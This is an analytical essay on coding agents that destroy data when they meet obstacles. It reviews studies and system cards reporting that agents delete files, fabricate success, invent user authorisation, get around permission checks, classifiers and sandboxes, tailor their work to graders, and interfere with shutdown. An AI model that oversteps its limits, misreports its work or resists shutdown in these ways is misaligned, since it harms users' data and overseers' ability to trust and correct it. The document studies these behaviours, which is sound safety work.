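The share of sessions affected must be even lower, because one session can contain several episodes. These categories also don't measure destruction. In a typical case of overreach, the developer asks a question about the code and the agent takes it as permission to change the code. Execution errors include wrong paths and malformed commands. These errors can destroy data, as the wiped directories showed, but agents corrected a fifth of them without help.

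About 90% of the episodes did no harm beyond wasting the developer's effort and reducing their trust. In 1,361 the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, usually by breaking code. In 11, or one per 1,870 sessions, the damage was hard to reverse. Not all 11 involved lost data. In one example an agent rewrote Git history and deleted uncommitted work, but in another it downgraded software packages.

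The figure for destructive decisions could be much higher, because some of the 1,361 milder episodes may also have been deletions that the developer quickly undid from Git. Counting every episode that damaged anything gives 6.7 per 100 sessions. The chance p of an unrequested destructive command should lie between these two figures, counting only commands that developers noticed and complained about.

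The lower figure may be an undercount. GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts on severity only 64% of the time. If 1% of the episodes it put in the milder group belonged in the serious one, the serious group would grow from 11 to 25. The figure also leaves out cases where developers repaired the damage without mentioning it. Most of the logs came from a tool that saves them inside the project folder, so an agent that deleted the folder may have deleted the log too.

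Even one in 1,870 isn't negligible for somebody who uses an agent all day. A developer who runs five sessions a day for 250 days runs 1,250 in a year, and the chance of at least one episode of hard-to-reverse damage is

1 − (1 − 11/20,574)^1,250 ≈ 0.49

This assumes that the rate is the same for everyone and hasn't changed. The rate probably has changed, since the logs go back to September 2024. Tang and colleagues found that objections per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while violations of explicit constraints and false reports of progress made up a growing share of the objections.

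In a comparison of agents inside code editors and on the command line, when an agent damaged something, the damage reached systems outside the project in 7.8% of command-line cases and 1.6% of editor cases. People tend to give agents larger jobs on the command line, including deployments, and watch them less closely. But the agents and tasks also differed, so the setting may not be the cause. The share of hard-to-reverse episodes was also about twice as high on the command line, though this is based on only about six episodes in one setting and five in the other.

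### How often agents meet errors

A session in which nothing blocks the agent can't contain over-recovery, so the number of obstacles matters as well as the number of sessions. If an agent meets k obstacles in a session, and each has a chance r of setting off a destructive response, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − r)^k, or about k × r when r is small

The baseline for obstacle removal is closer to the rate per obstacle than to the rate per session. If sessions averaged three obstacles, one destructive response per 1,870 sessions would mean about one per 5,600 obstacles.

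Nobody has measured k for ordinary work, but obstacles are common. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,794 runs of command-line agents, built from seven models and three harnesses, on Terminal-Bench, where each task runs in a disposable container. Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the 610 successful runs, so a rule that made them stop at every error would have ended most of those runs early.

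Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, Zhao and colleagues marked the point after which the agent never recovered. Only 18% of the runs ended soon after that point. In 24%, the agent mostly kept trying to fix the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps. One would expect an agent to do damage in this situation, because it keeps choosing commands based on a wrong diagnosis. The PocketOS agent was doing much the same when it deleted a storage volume to fix a mismatched credential.

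Agents fabricated success in 26% of the failed runs, claiming results and backing them with fake evidence. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery. This fits the earlier suggestion that agents fake success when they have no damage to hide, since most of these agents were covering up an unfinished task.

The damage from a mistake about a folder depends on the task. In one run, GPT-5 tried to change into a repository's folder, the command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong place and found out only when Git reported that there was no repository there. Because GPT-5 was creating files, the mistake only misplaced them. Gupta's agent made the same kind of mistake while moving files, and destroyed them.

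Zhao and colleagues didn't count destructive actions. Terminal-Bench also gives agents no reason to avoid them, because it tests only the final state of a disposable container. An agent can delete whatever is in its way and still pass. The models in the study, mostly from 2025, passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks, depending on the harness. Newer models fail less often, which should leave fewer long, hopeless repair attempts.

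### A test with a deadline and nobody to ask

Agents rarely destroy data in ordinary use, so observing it there takes a great many sessions. The alternative is to put a model in a situation designed to elicit destructive actions. Anthropic built two such tests for Claude Mythos Preview.

In the simulated-production test, the model is partway through a task when it is told to finish it. The task is hard to complete without side effects, time is short, and no human is available to give guidance, so the model has to investigate and look for a safe way forward. A run counts as destructive if the model exceeds its permissions and disrupts other users or services. It counts as ineffective if the model refuses before establishing that there is a real risk, or gives up at the first difficulty. The ineffective category prevents a model from scoring well by doing nothing.

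Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of runs and ineffective in another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, gives total failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. These totals combine the two kinds of failure, so they don't show how often Opus 4.5 was destructive, and most of its failures may have been cases where it gave up too early.

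In this test, another model simulates the computer by writing the output of each command, so Mythos Preview may again have suspected a test. The scenarios also combine all the pressures, so Anthropic would have to rerun them with a human available, or without the deadline, to learn which pressures matter.

### Replaying real sessions

For its other test, Anthropic searched its own staff's Claude Code sessions for cases in which a model had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as forcing a Git operation, deleting files or killing running jobs. As in its experiment on emotion patterns, it cut each session off just before the destructive act and let a model continue, this time for a single action, which a second model judged.

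Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6, whichever model had produced the original session. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports rates of 18–25% for Mythos Preview and 40–48% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns that the size of the gap depends heavily on which model's sessions it replays, because a model continuing another model's work is in a position it might never have reached by itself.

These rates look alarming next to 0.3%, but they say little about how often a model destroys anything, because Anthropic chose the moments for having ended badly. Suppose a model passes through 10,000 risky moments. In 100 of them it does something destructive half of the time, and in the other 9,900 it does so once in a thousand:

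| Moments | Chance of a destructive act | Destructive acts | Expected again on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 9,900 | 0.1% | about 10 | about 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.6% overall | about 60 | about 25 |

Replaying the 60 bad moments led to destructive actions about 42% of the time, although the model was destructive in only 0.6% of all the moments. The replay test is good for comparing models on the same hard cases, but it can't measure how often destructive actions happen overall.

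The destructive act was seldom inevitable. Both models did something else more than half of the time, even from the exact point where a model had once gone wrong. One deletion in a log is therefore weak evidence of what a model would usually do there. Showing that a model tends to respond to an obstacle by deleting things requires running the model many times from the same point.

In June 2026, with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic published a longer version of the replay test that let each model take up to eight actions after the cut, in simulated coding environments. This catches models that look around before deleting something, which a one-action test would miss. Mythos 5 did about as badly as Mythos Preview, and both were more prone to destructive actions than Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's destructive actions also tended to have a larger impact and more often bypassed safety guardrails, so Anthropic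 called the model an apparent regression in this area. The company added that destructive behaviour remained rare in absolute terms, and that it flags 1–2% of sessions.

Opus 4.8 behaved better despite being the weaker model overall, so more capable models are not automatically safer in this respect. According to Anthropic, people who tried Opus 4.8 before its release complained that it sometimes deleted files when this was only debatably necessary, and that it often stopped early to ask unnecessary questions.

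### Monitoring real use

Anthropic's later cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have no separate section on destructive actions, but they do report findings from the company's monitoring of internal use. Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions. Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around broken permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. Both models did this in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that they were trying to finish the user's task.

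These are responses to obstacles, though most of them probably destroyed nothing. The rate is also less tiny than it looks. A completion is one response from the model, and a long session can contain hundreds. If a session had 200 completions and each had an independent chance of 0.01%, then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200 ≈ 0.02

or about 2% of such sessions would include at least one attempt. The true share is lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and because a model that tries one workaround often tries several in a row. But a rate per completion can make the same behaviour look a hundred times rarer than a rate per session does.

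OpenAI's evidence on GPT-5.6 is consistent with the Mythos 5 result. In OpenAI's agentic coding tests, the GPT-5.6 models went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, including by taking actions nobody had asked for, although the absolute rates remained low.

### Tasks that involve deleting

These rates all average over many kinds of work. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three areas of work separately and compared the files in the repository before and after each run. A run counted as an unrequested deletion if a file disappeared and the task didn't call for its removal. This method doesn't depend on user complaints or a judge's opinion. The table gives some of the results as shares of runs.

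| Agent and model | Writing code | Managing files | Running and testing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 0.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 0.0% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 17.0% | 3.5% |
| Agno, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

How often agents deleted files they should have kept depended far more on the kind of task than on the choice of agent. Claude Code never did so while writing or running code, but did in about one run in eight when asked to move or remove things. In one group of these tasks, Do and colleagues planted a file from another project in a folder and asked the agent to remove whatever didn't belong. Agents often didn't check which files depended on which, and removed the wrong file.

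That is a mistake about which file to delete, with no obstacle involved, so these figures belong with plain accidents and with p₂, the commands an agent sends only because it is wrong about the files. Agno's low figure with Gemini is weak evidence that the pair is safe, because it failed to do what the task asked in 70.5% of the file-management runs, and an agent that gets little done has fewer chances to delete the wrong file.

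Adding written warnings to the prompt didn't reliably prevent unrequested deletions. Do and colleagues tested rules such as an instruction to inspect the relevant files first, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaged over the three areas, the deletion rate fell from 7.0% to 4.5% in OpenHands but rose from 3.3% to 5.0% in smolagents. When they also gave the agents narrower, task-specific tools, the rates fell to 4.4% in OpenHands and 2.5% in smolagents, although OpenHands could still bypass those tools with its own file editor and shell commands. The differences are small, and the rise in smolagents may be chance, but Lemkin's agent also violated his code freeze.

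### What each rate is a rate of

| Source | Rate | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 39% | Deletions | Public reports of harm or of a working attack |
| Tang and colleagues | 10.2% | Overreach, mostly harmless | Episodes in which a developer objected |
| Tang and colleagues | 0.05% | Hard-to-reverse damage | Recorded sessions |
| Zhao and colleagues | 71% | Recovery from at least one error | Successful benchmark runs |
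| Zhao and colleagues | 26% | Fabricated success | Failed benchmark runs |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 0.3% | Destructive actions | Simulated runs under pressure |
| *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Mythos Preview | 18–25% | Destructive next actions | Replays of moments that had ended badly |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 card | 1–2% | Flagged destructive behaviour | Sessions |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Under 0.01% | Workarounds, mostly harmless to data | Monitored completions |
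| Do and colleagues | 3.5–24% | Unrequested file deletions | File-management tasks |

Mythos Preview appears in this table with rates of 0.3% and 18–25%, both from tests that Anthropic ran on the same model. The second is at least 60 times the first because the replays begin where a model has already gone wrong once. Each rate holds only for the situations in which somebody measured it. To turn such a figure into a rate for ordinary work, one would have to know how often ordinary work leads to those situations:

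p = P(situation) × P(destruction in that situation), added up over all situations

If one session in a thousand put a model under the kind of pressure that Anthropic simulated, a 0.3% rate of destructive behavior under that pressure would add three destructive sessions per million. If one session in ten did, it would add 300. Nobody has published how often real sessions involve this pressure, so the tests can be used to rank models but not to estimate how often users will encounter destructive behavior.

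The two studies also count different things. In Anthropic's replay tests, skipping a Git check and changing a production database can both count as destructive. Tang and colleagues found 11 serious episodes, each of which a developer noticed, complained about and couldn't easily undo. This difference in what was counted must explain part of the gap between 1–2% of sessions and 0.05%, and differences in the models, users or monitoring might explain the rest.

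Very few of these rates isolate over-recovery, because most of the researchers didn't record whether the agent had met an obstacle first. Two tests are exceptions because they build a difficulty into every run. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 0.3% of runs in Anthropic's simulated-production test, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to avoid destructive action in 17% of runs in OpenAI's test of conflicting edits. Until someone runs both models through the same test, it is unclear how much of that difference comes from the models.

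## What drives over-recovery when the agent has nothing to gain

An agent gains nothing by deleting a table, so the deletion needs another explanation. Training may reward agents for finishing a task without penalizing them for what they break. Agents may read instructions as allowing more than the user meant, misunderstand the state of the machine, or copy human engineers in a hurry. An agent might also be concerned for its own fate after all, for example if it associates failing a task with being replaced. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

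| Candidate cause | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Reward for finished tasks, with little penalty for side effects | Training on tasks makes over-recovery more common, and penalties for damage make it rarer |
| Instructions read too permissively | The agent stops when it learns plainly what is off limits |
| Poor tracking of the state of the machine | The agent stops when it sees accurate information |
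| Imitation of hurried human engineers | A model that has only learned to predict text already does it |
| Concern for the agent's own fate | It becomes more common when failure would threaten the agent |

A single incident rarely shows how much each of these causes contributed. The PocketOS agent seems to have been wrong about what the volume served, it used a token that Crane had created for something else, and it may have been copying a fix that developers use on empty test databases. To tell the causes apart, researchers have to change one thing at a time and see whether the agent still takes the destructive action.

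### How training can favour the risky fix

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored above average more likely. Suppose the task is to get tests to pass, and an existing table is in the way. In 20 attempts, the model deletes the table 10 times and stops to ask 10 times. Eight of the deletions lead to passing tests. If the grader gives 1 point for passing tests and 0 otherwise, the average score is 8/20 = 0.4. The eight successful deletions score above average and all ten attempts that stopped to ask score below it, so training makes the model delete more and ask less.

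This happens because the grader ignores both good questions and lost data. Suppose it now gives *a* points for a sensible question and takes away *m* points when a deletion destroys data that somebody needed. If a deletion makes the tests pass with probability *s* and destroys such data with probability *x*, it earns more than asking whenever

s − xm > a

With *s* at 0.8 and *x* at 0.1 (all these figures are invented), the average scores are:

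| What the grader rewards | Delete the table | Stop and ask |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests only | 0.8 | 0 |
| Passing tests, and 0.5 for a question | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The same, minus 1 for lost data | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The same, minus 5 for lost data | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Because the damage is rare, deletion still scores higher on average even when the penalty for damage equals the reward for success. The penalty has to exceed 3 points, or 6 if the grader detects only half of the losses. A larger reward for asking questions would also work, but above 0.8 points the model would score highest by asking about every table, including worthless ones. OpenAI's training with conflicting edits corrects the scoring for one kind of damage by rewarding the model for leaving the user's changes alone.

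Anthropic saw an episode of this kind while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug in the scenario left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. As it considered doing this, a pattern that the researchers associate with guilt and shame was active in the model. The researchers worried that training on such episodes could teach a model to ignore implied restrictions elsewhere. They also searched the training data for phrases and commands typical of the model's unwanted actions, and in some cases found examples that had specifically reinforced closely related behaviour.

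Training can also teach a model to tailor its work to its grader. In a version of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was thinking about being graded. These became more common during training, mostly in coding tasks with easily exploited graders. When the researchers weakened these signs, the model put less effort into announcing that it had followed instructions, and its reward fell. Because the change mostly affected how the model presented its work, the finding shows that reward can shape what a model displays to a grader, but not that reward makes agents delete things.

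Anthropic's comparison of the pretrained and final versions of Mythos Preview is less favourable to the reward explanation. The final model was more overeager but took destructive actions slightly less often. If reward for finished tasks were the only influence, destructive actions should have become more common too. However, Anthropic had adjusted the training several times to discourage this conduct, and patterns linked to rigour were stronger in the final model than in the pretrained one. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of task rewards and those adjustments. Isolating the effect of the rewards would require training two copies of one model, with a penalty for damage in only one.

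The same result gives some support to imitation as an explanation, since the pretrained model also took destructive actions. Its training data probably included a lot of advice to clear errors by deleting something and starting again. People who write such advice don't always mention the checks they made first, so a model could learn the fix without learning when it is safe. But, as with concealment, the transcripts may have prompted the behavior.

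### The same error, delivered differently

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether an agent's response to an obstacle depends on how the obstacle is reported to it, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It compared returning an error as the result of the failed command, as normally happens, with restating the error in a note placed where the user's messages go. It also varied whether the conversation still contained the failed command and whether the model received a sentence of advice.

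The first study tested each model in 720 conversations, which combined 60 invented scenarios, three kinds of error and four ways of delivering the error. The agent was supposed to retry after a temporary failure, correct a faulty command, and stop and tell the user if it lacked permission. When a temporary failure was reported in the usual way, five of the first six models retried in at most 37% of cases. The same five almost always responded correctly when the error came in a note instead and the failed command was gone from the conversation. But without the sentence of advice, the note made two models worse at stopping when they should have.

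The second study, with 900 conversations per model, produced a more extreme result for Llama-3.3-70B. It covers errors that the model couldn't fix:

| How the error arrived | Share of cases in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| As the result of the failed command | 95% |
| In a note added to the user's original request, with the failed command removed | 2% |
| In a new user message, with the failed command kept | 100% |

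The two notes had the same wording, including an instruction to tell the user what had happened. In follow-up tests on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, adding "Do not call any tool again" to the note didn't make the model stop in any of 60 cases. A new user message after the failed command made it stop in 59.

Woo and colleagues then tried this on a real coding agent, Qwen Code, running either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B. In each of six tasks, the agent had to fetch data from a service, write a results file and check it with tests. When the service refused access, the agent could not get the data, so any results file it wrote was fabricated.

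| Service refuses access | Qwen3-8B, usual delivery | Qwen3-32B, usual delivery | Both models, with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the problem | 4 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs | 12 of 12 runs |
| Fabricated a result | 2 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs | 0 of 12 runs |
| Average requests to the service | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1 |

This is a large difference in a very small sample. If chance alone had decided which 5 of the 24 runs contained a fabrication, all 5 would have fallen among the runs without the note about 2% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because both models worked on the same six tasks. Repeating the runs wouldn't add evidence, because Woo and colleagues had set the models to give the same output every time. The note was less useful when the failure was temporary. With it, Qwen3-32B passed all six tasks instead of three, but Qwen3-8B passed two instead of three.

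The note in the coding test also changed two things at once, moving the error and adding advice to report it. The comparison between the two Llama notes is better evidence about delivery because the advice was the same in both.

A fixed drive to continue whatever happens can't easily explain these results. Llama-3.3-70B went from almost always stopping to almost never stopping when the form of the conversation changed, even though the model, the error and the incentives stayed the same. Training on finished tasks could still have given the models a habit of continuing that a prominent user message interrupts. But if changing where a note appears is enough to interrupt that habit, it is weaker than the phrase "whatever it takes" suggests.

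These models are much smaller than the ones behind Codex or Claude Code, and the experiments measured retries and fabrications, not deletions. There is some evidence that a stronger model's behavior also depends on its instructions. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 deliberately impossible computer tasks, such as forwarding an email that didn't exist. The model should have reported the problem, but it sometimes made up the missing email and sent it. It did this less often when its standing instructions discouraged it.

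### What goes on in the model before a destructive act

Anthropic's experiments with emotion patterns in Mythos Preview come closest to showing what makes a model go ahead with a deletion. A model internally represents the text it is working on as long lists of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers while the model processed stories about, for example, a peaceful character, and compared them with the numbers for other stories. The difference is the pattern for "peaceful". They then added this pattern to the model's internal numbers at every step while it wrote, a technique called steering. Everything else stayed the same, so any change in the model's behavior was caused by the added pattern.

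The patterns for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and destroy more, while those for frustration and paranoia did the reverse. The researchers also obtained patterns for personality traits by prompting models to act out different characters. Strengthening the pattern for "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical" made the model deliberate more and destroy less.

Deliberation seems to connect these results. The researchers generally found that a model was less likely to do something destructive if it reasoned in writing before its next command, apparently because the reasoning drew attention to the risks. They suspect that positive patterns push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and think, much as people in a bad mood tend to brood. If so, the comparison with a hurried engineer needs adjusting, because a relaxed engineer who doesn't double-check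 would match these measurements better than a stressed one.

The experiments used only sessions that had ended in a destructive act, so they help explain why the model didn't stop, but not why it was about to delete something.

One session provides a clue to what drives over-recovery. A user asked the model to fix a bug and upload the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the signing credentials and rightly said so. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then began searching for credentials it wasn't supposed to have. After each failed attempt, a pattern for persisting became active. Patterns for trying a fallback or another approach accompanied the model's later, more drastic attempts. A pattern associated with finding a reward grew stronger as it made partial progress.

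Patterns for security risk were also active. Anthropic speculates that the model gave more weight to accomplishing the user's goals than to its assessment of the risk. The session involved no deletion, but the model stopped at an obstacle and then started again because a person seemed to expect it. A user's impatience can therefore make an agent more persistent.

### Ignorance, and beliefs that suit the task

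If agents destroyed data only because they tracked the machine's state poorly, they would always do it by mistake (p₂) and never knowingly (p₁), and there should be no sign in the model that it was doing anything wrong.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 concludes that the model sometimes represents its reckless or destructive actions internally as transgressive while it carries them out. The evidence comes mainly from a tool that translates the model's internal numbers into short descriptions in ordinary language. In one test, the model had instructions not to access the internet directly. In its written reasoning, it presented its next step as a connection check, but the tool's output described the step as a deliberate way around the rule. In another test, the model described an image it couldn't see, and the tool's output indicated that the model was making the description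 up.

This is some evidence that ignorance isn't the whole explanation, but it isn't decisive. Anthropic warns that the tool can make things up, and that its descriptions show only what the model associates with its situation, which may not be what drives its actions. The detailed examples also involve rule-breaking and fabrication rather than data loss.

A model can represent an action as dangerous and still take it. In the session with the missing credentials, Anthropic strengthened Mythos Preview's internal pattern for unsafe and risky code, and the model often refused to continue. When the researchers weakened the pattern, the model pursued the task by ordinary means and didn't seem to consider searching for credentials. In some other cases, a moderate increase made the bad action more likely, and only a large one led to a refusal. A weak representation of danger may lead the model to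 consider the action without being strong enough to stop it.

Some false beliefs fit neither p₁ nor p₂ well, since the agent seems to hold them partly because they let it continue. The best evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems after a configuration error left them connected to the internet. For an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through its session, with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the session's outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

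Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently in its incident. It recognised that its target was a real company, assumed the target was part of the exercise, and deleted some of the company's records. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, as one would expect of an agent that interprets its permissions too broadly. The same kind of damage can therefore have different main causes in two models from the same developer.

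*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reached similar conclusions about a separate incident in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In simulated replications, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The investigation found similar results in models from other developers, so the problem isn't confined to Claude.

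A confused agent should sometimes mistake simulated people for real ones, as well as real people for simulated ones. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Mythos 5 never wrongly argued that simulated people were real. Its errors all favoured carrying on, which the institute calls motivated reasoning.

All of these models had instructions to attack something, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often coding agents delete files. But the same method would work well for studying coding agents. Researchers could give a fresh copy of the PocketOS agent's model the same project files, but no task, and ask what the volume was for. If it answered that the volume might belong to production, the agent's guess about staging would look more like a belief that suited the task than like ignorance.

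Agents may adjust their view of what the user has allowed in the same way. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5 found rare cases in which an automatic check blocked a command for lack of authorisation, and the model then argued that the command had been authorised. In one case, a user had asked the model to publish a web page. When the check stopped it from overwriting a separate source file, the model reasoned that the overwriting was covered "less explicitly", although nobody had given that permission. In another case, the model invented a message from the user confirming a change to an experiment, and then made the change.

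If generous reading of instructions were an independent cause, agents would do it before they hit any obstacle. In the web page case, the model made its argument only after it was blocked, which suggests that the push to finish led to the generous reading. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, so they can't show whether this is the usual order.

### Concern for the agent's own fate

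There is little evidence that destructive agents are trying to preserve themselves. The closest case in Anthropic's monitoring involved Mythos 5 agents that were solving maths problems and had accidentally been given the same working folder. They shared files, tools and a limit on requests. Many shut down the others' processes and took steps to protect their own from being shut down. This resembles self-preservation, but each agent's task would explain it, because an agent couldn't finish its work if its process was shut down, and the others were using up resources it needed.

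The model also gave up too early at times, which fits badly with a strong drive to keep running or to complete the task at any cost. In one session, a user asked Mythos 5 to search a collection of papers thoroughly. It made one request, reported that there was nothing relevant, and stopped. Anthropic's tool for describing internal activity suggested that the model associated that moment with running out of room for text, although it had 2.43 million tokens (short pieces of text) left.

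A proper test would vary the consequences of failure for the agent. Researchers could tell it in half of the runs that a model that fails will be replaced, and in the other half that failure has no consequences. If deletions were equally common in both, that would suggest the agent's concern for its own fate doesn't drive them. The experiments on emotion patterns and error delivery didn't vary these consequences.

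### How far Anthropic's judgement can be trusted

Anthropic thinks that Mythos Preview's reckless acts were attempts to do the user's task. In April 2026 it also didn't believe that any version it had tested would consistently work towards some other unwanted outcome. In its September assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic again found no goals beyond the assigned task. It defined recklessness as a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

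Nobody outside Anthropic has comparable evidence. The company can read the full sessions, inspect the model's internal activity, search the training data and re-run a session with details changed. The conclusion also isn't especially flattering, since it means Anthropic released models willing to do harm to finish a job. But a hidden goal would be far worse for a company that sells these models, so Anthropic has an interest in not finding one.

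Anthropic has also had to correct itself. In April it admitted that it hadn't known how much risk the early versions posed when it first gave them to its own staff, because its automated tests did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well. In July it wrote that the models in the cybersecurity incidents appeared to have believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model had written. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four incidents, but a search of about 481 million found no others of similar severity. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, investigate with wide access to transcripts and staff.

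Even more access wouldn't rule out that a model has a goal of its own. Such a model might do the user's task because it serves that goal for now, and its sessions would then look like those of a model that cares only about the task. Anthropic has good evidence that the harmful acts it examined served the assigned task. The evidence is weaker for the prediction that the same models would stay within their tasks under other conditions.

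The assigned task is enough to explain the deletions in this field. If the task requires getting rid of an error, that fully accounts for an agent deleting the table that causes it. A hidden goal would add to the explanation only if the deletion also served that goal, and nobody has suggested any such goal that wiping a car-rental database would serve.

### What "drive" can mean here

A drive here means a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. An agent has a task-completion drive if, across many kinds of obstacle, it is more inclined to keep going than the user would want. An agent can have this drive without feeling any urge to finish, and the emotion patterns in Mythos Preview don't show that the model feels one.

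To be useful, the disposition has to be stable, in the sense that the same model responds in much the same way when the same conditions return. It doesn't have to be equally strong everywhere. In the three forms of delivery, Llama-3.3-70B failed to stop in 5%, 98% and 0% of cases. The average is 34%, which describes none of them. A single number for a model's drive would be equally misleading, so it makes more sense to think of the drive as a set of probabilities:

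P(agent pushes on | obstacle, instructions, form of the error, ...)

This behavior can also change quickly from one model to the next. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests of Claude models in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by leaving a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

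This test measures boundary-crossing, not deletion, and Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so part of the drop may come from recognising the test. But if most of the drop is real, a round of training can either leave the tendency to push past obstacles strong or weaken it, so the tendency isn't inevitable in capable agents. That is easier to explain if the tendency comes from what developers reward than if it comes from anything the agent wants for itself.

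## Whether these incidents give a baseline for reading survival-like behaviour

Some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which looks much more like self-protection than deleting a database does. The deletions affect how to interpret this behaviour, and the argument has four steps:

1. Coding agents sometimes take extreme measures against obstacles that don't threaten them.
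2. A shutdown that arrives before the agent has finished is also an obstacle to its task.
3. An agent that takes extreme measures against such a shutdown may therefore be treating it like any other obstacle, so the act doesn't by itself show a survival drive.
4. Only the excess counts as evidence of a survival drive, meaning how much more often or more drastically the agent acts against a shutdown than against a comparable obstacle that leaves it running.

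One good case is enough for the first step, and the PocketOS deletion provides it. The fourth step needs rates.

### What the excess is worth

Suppose an agent interferes with a shutdown, and an observer wants to know whether it has a survival drive. Let S be the hypothesis that it has a survival drive as well as a task-completion drive, and not-S the hypothesis that it has only a task-completion drive. If E is the interference, the same calculation as for an agent's confession, known as Bayes' rule, gives

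odds of S after E = odds of S before E × P(E | S) / P(E | not S)

The baseline supplies the bottom of the fraction. If the agent removes neutral obstacles in 20% of runs, a task-completion drive alone should make it interfere with a shutdown that blocks its task about as often. All the figures in this table are invented, and the observer starts out 10% sure that the agent has a survival drive:

| Interference with a survival drive | Interference without one | Fraction | Observer's belief afterwards |
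|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 20% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |
| 22% | 1% | 22 | 71% |
| 60% | 1% | 60 | 87% |

In the last two rows, the observer ignores the baseline and assumes that an agent without a survival drive would almost never interfere with a shutdown. Under that assumption, the same act looks like strong evidence of such a drive.

An experimenter can directly measure how often an agent removes neutral obstacles and how often it removes shutdowns. If the rates are 20% and 22%, the experimenter needs about 3,300 runs of each kind for the gap to be twice its standard error. If they are 20% and 60%, a few dozen of each will usually be enough. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing odds instead of subtracting percentages, because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than a rise from 50% to 54%. By that measure, a rise from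 20% to 22% multiplies the odds by 1.13, and a rise from 20% to 60% multiplies them by 6.

The baseline also has to exclude mistakes like the loss of Gupta's files, because an agent that has just read a shutdown notice usually knows what it is interfering with. Counting those mistakes could hide a survival drive. If half of the neutral removals in the example were mistakes, the right baseline would be 10%, and a shutdown rate of 22% would exceed it by 12 points instead of 2.

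### Google DeepMind's reanalysis

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task. Their organisation, Palisade Research, first reported this in 2025, and in July that year a Google DeepMind team that included Neel Nanda investigated the cause.

The team rebuilt the experiment, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request a series of maths problems and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down, so the model couldn't both make that request and submit its answers.

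| What the team changed | Runs in which Gemini made the request at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| An advance warning that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| A clear statement that allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The original instructions, but with the shutdown after the answers are in | 100% |

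Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The team counted anything except an immediate request as a failure, including attempts to submit the answers early or save them, so Gemini's 7% doesn't mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of runs.

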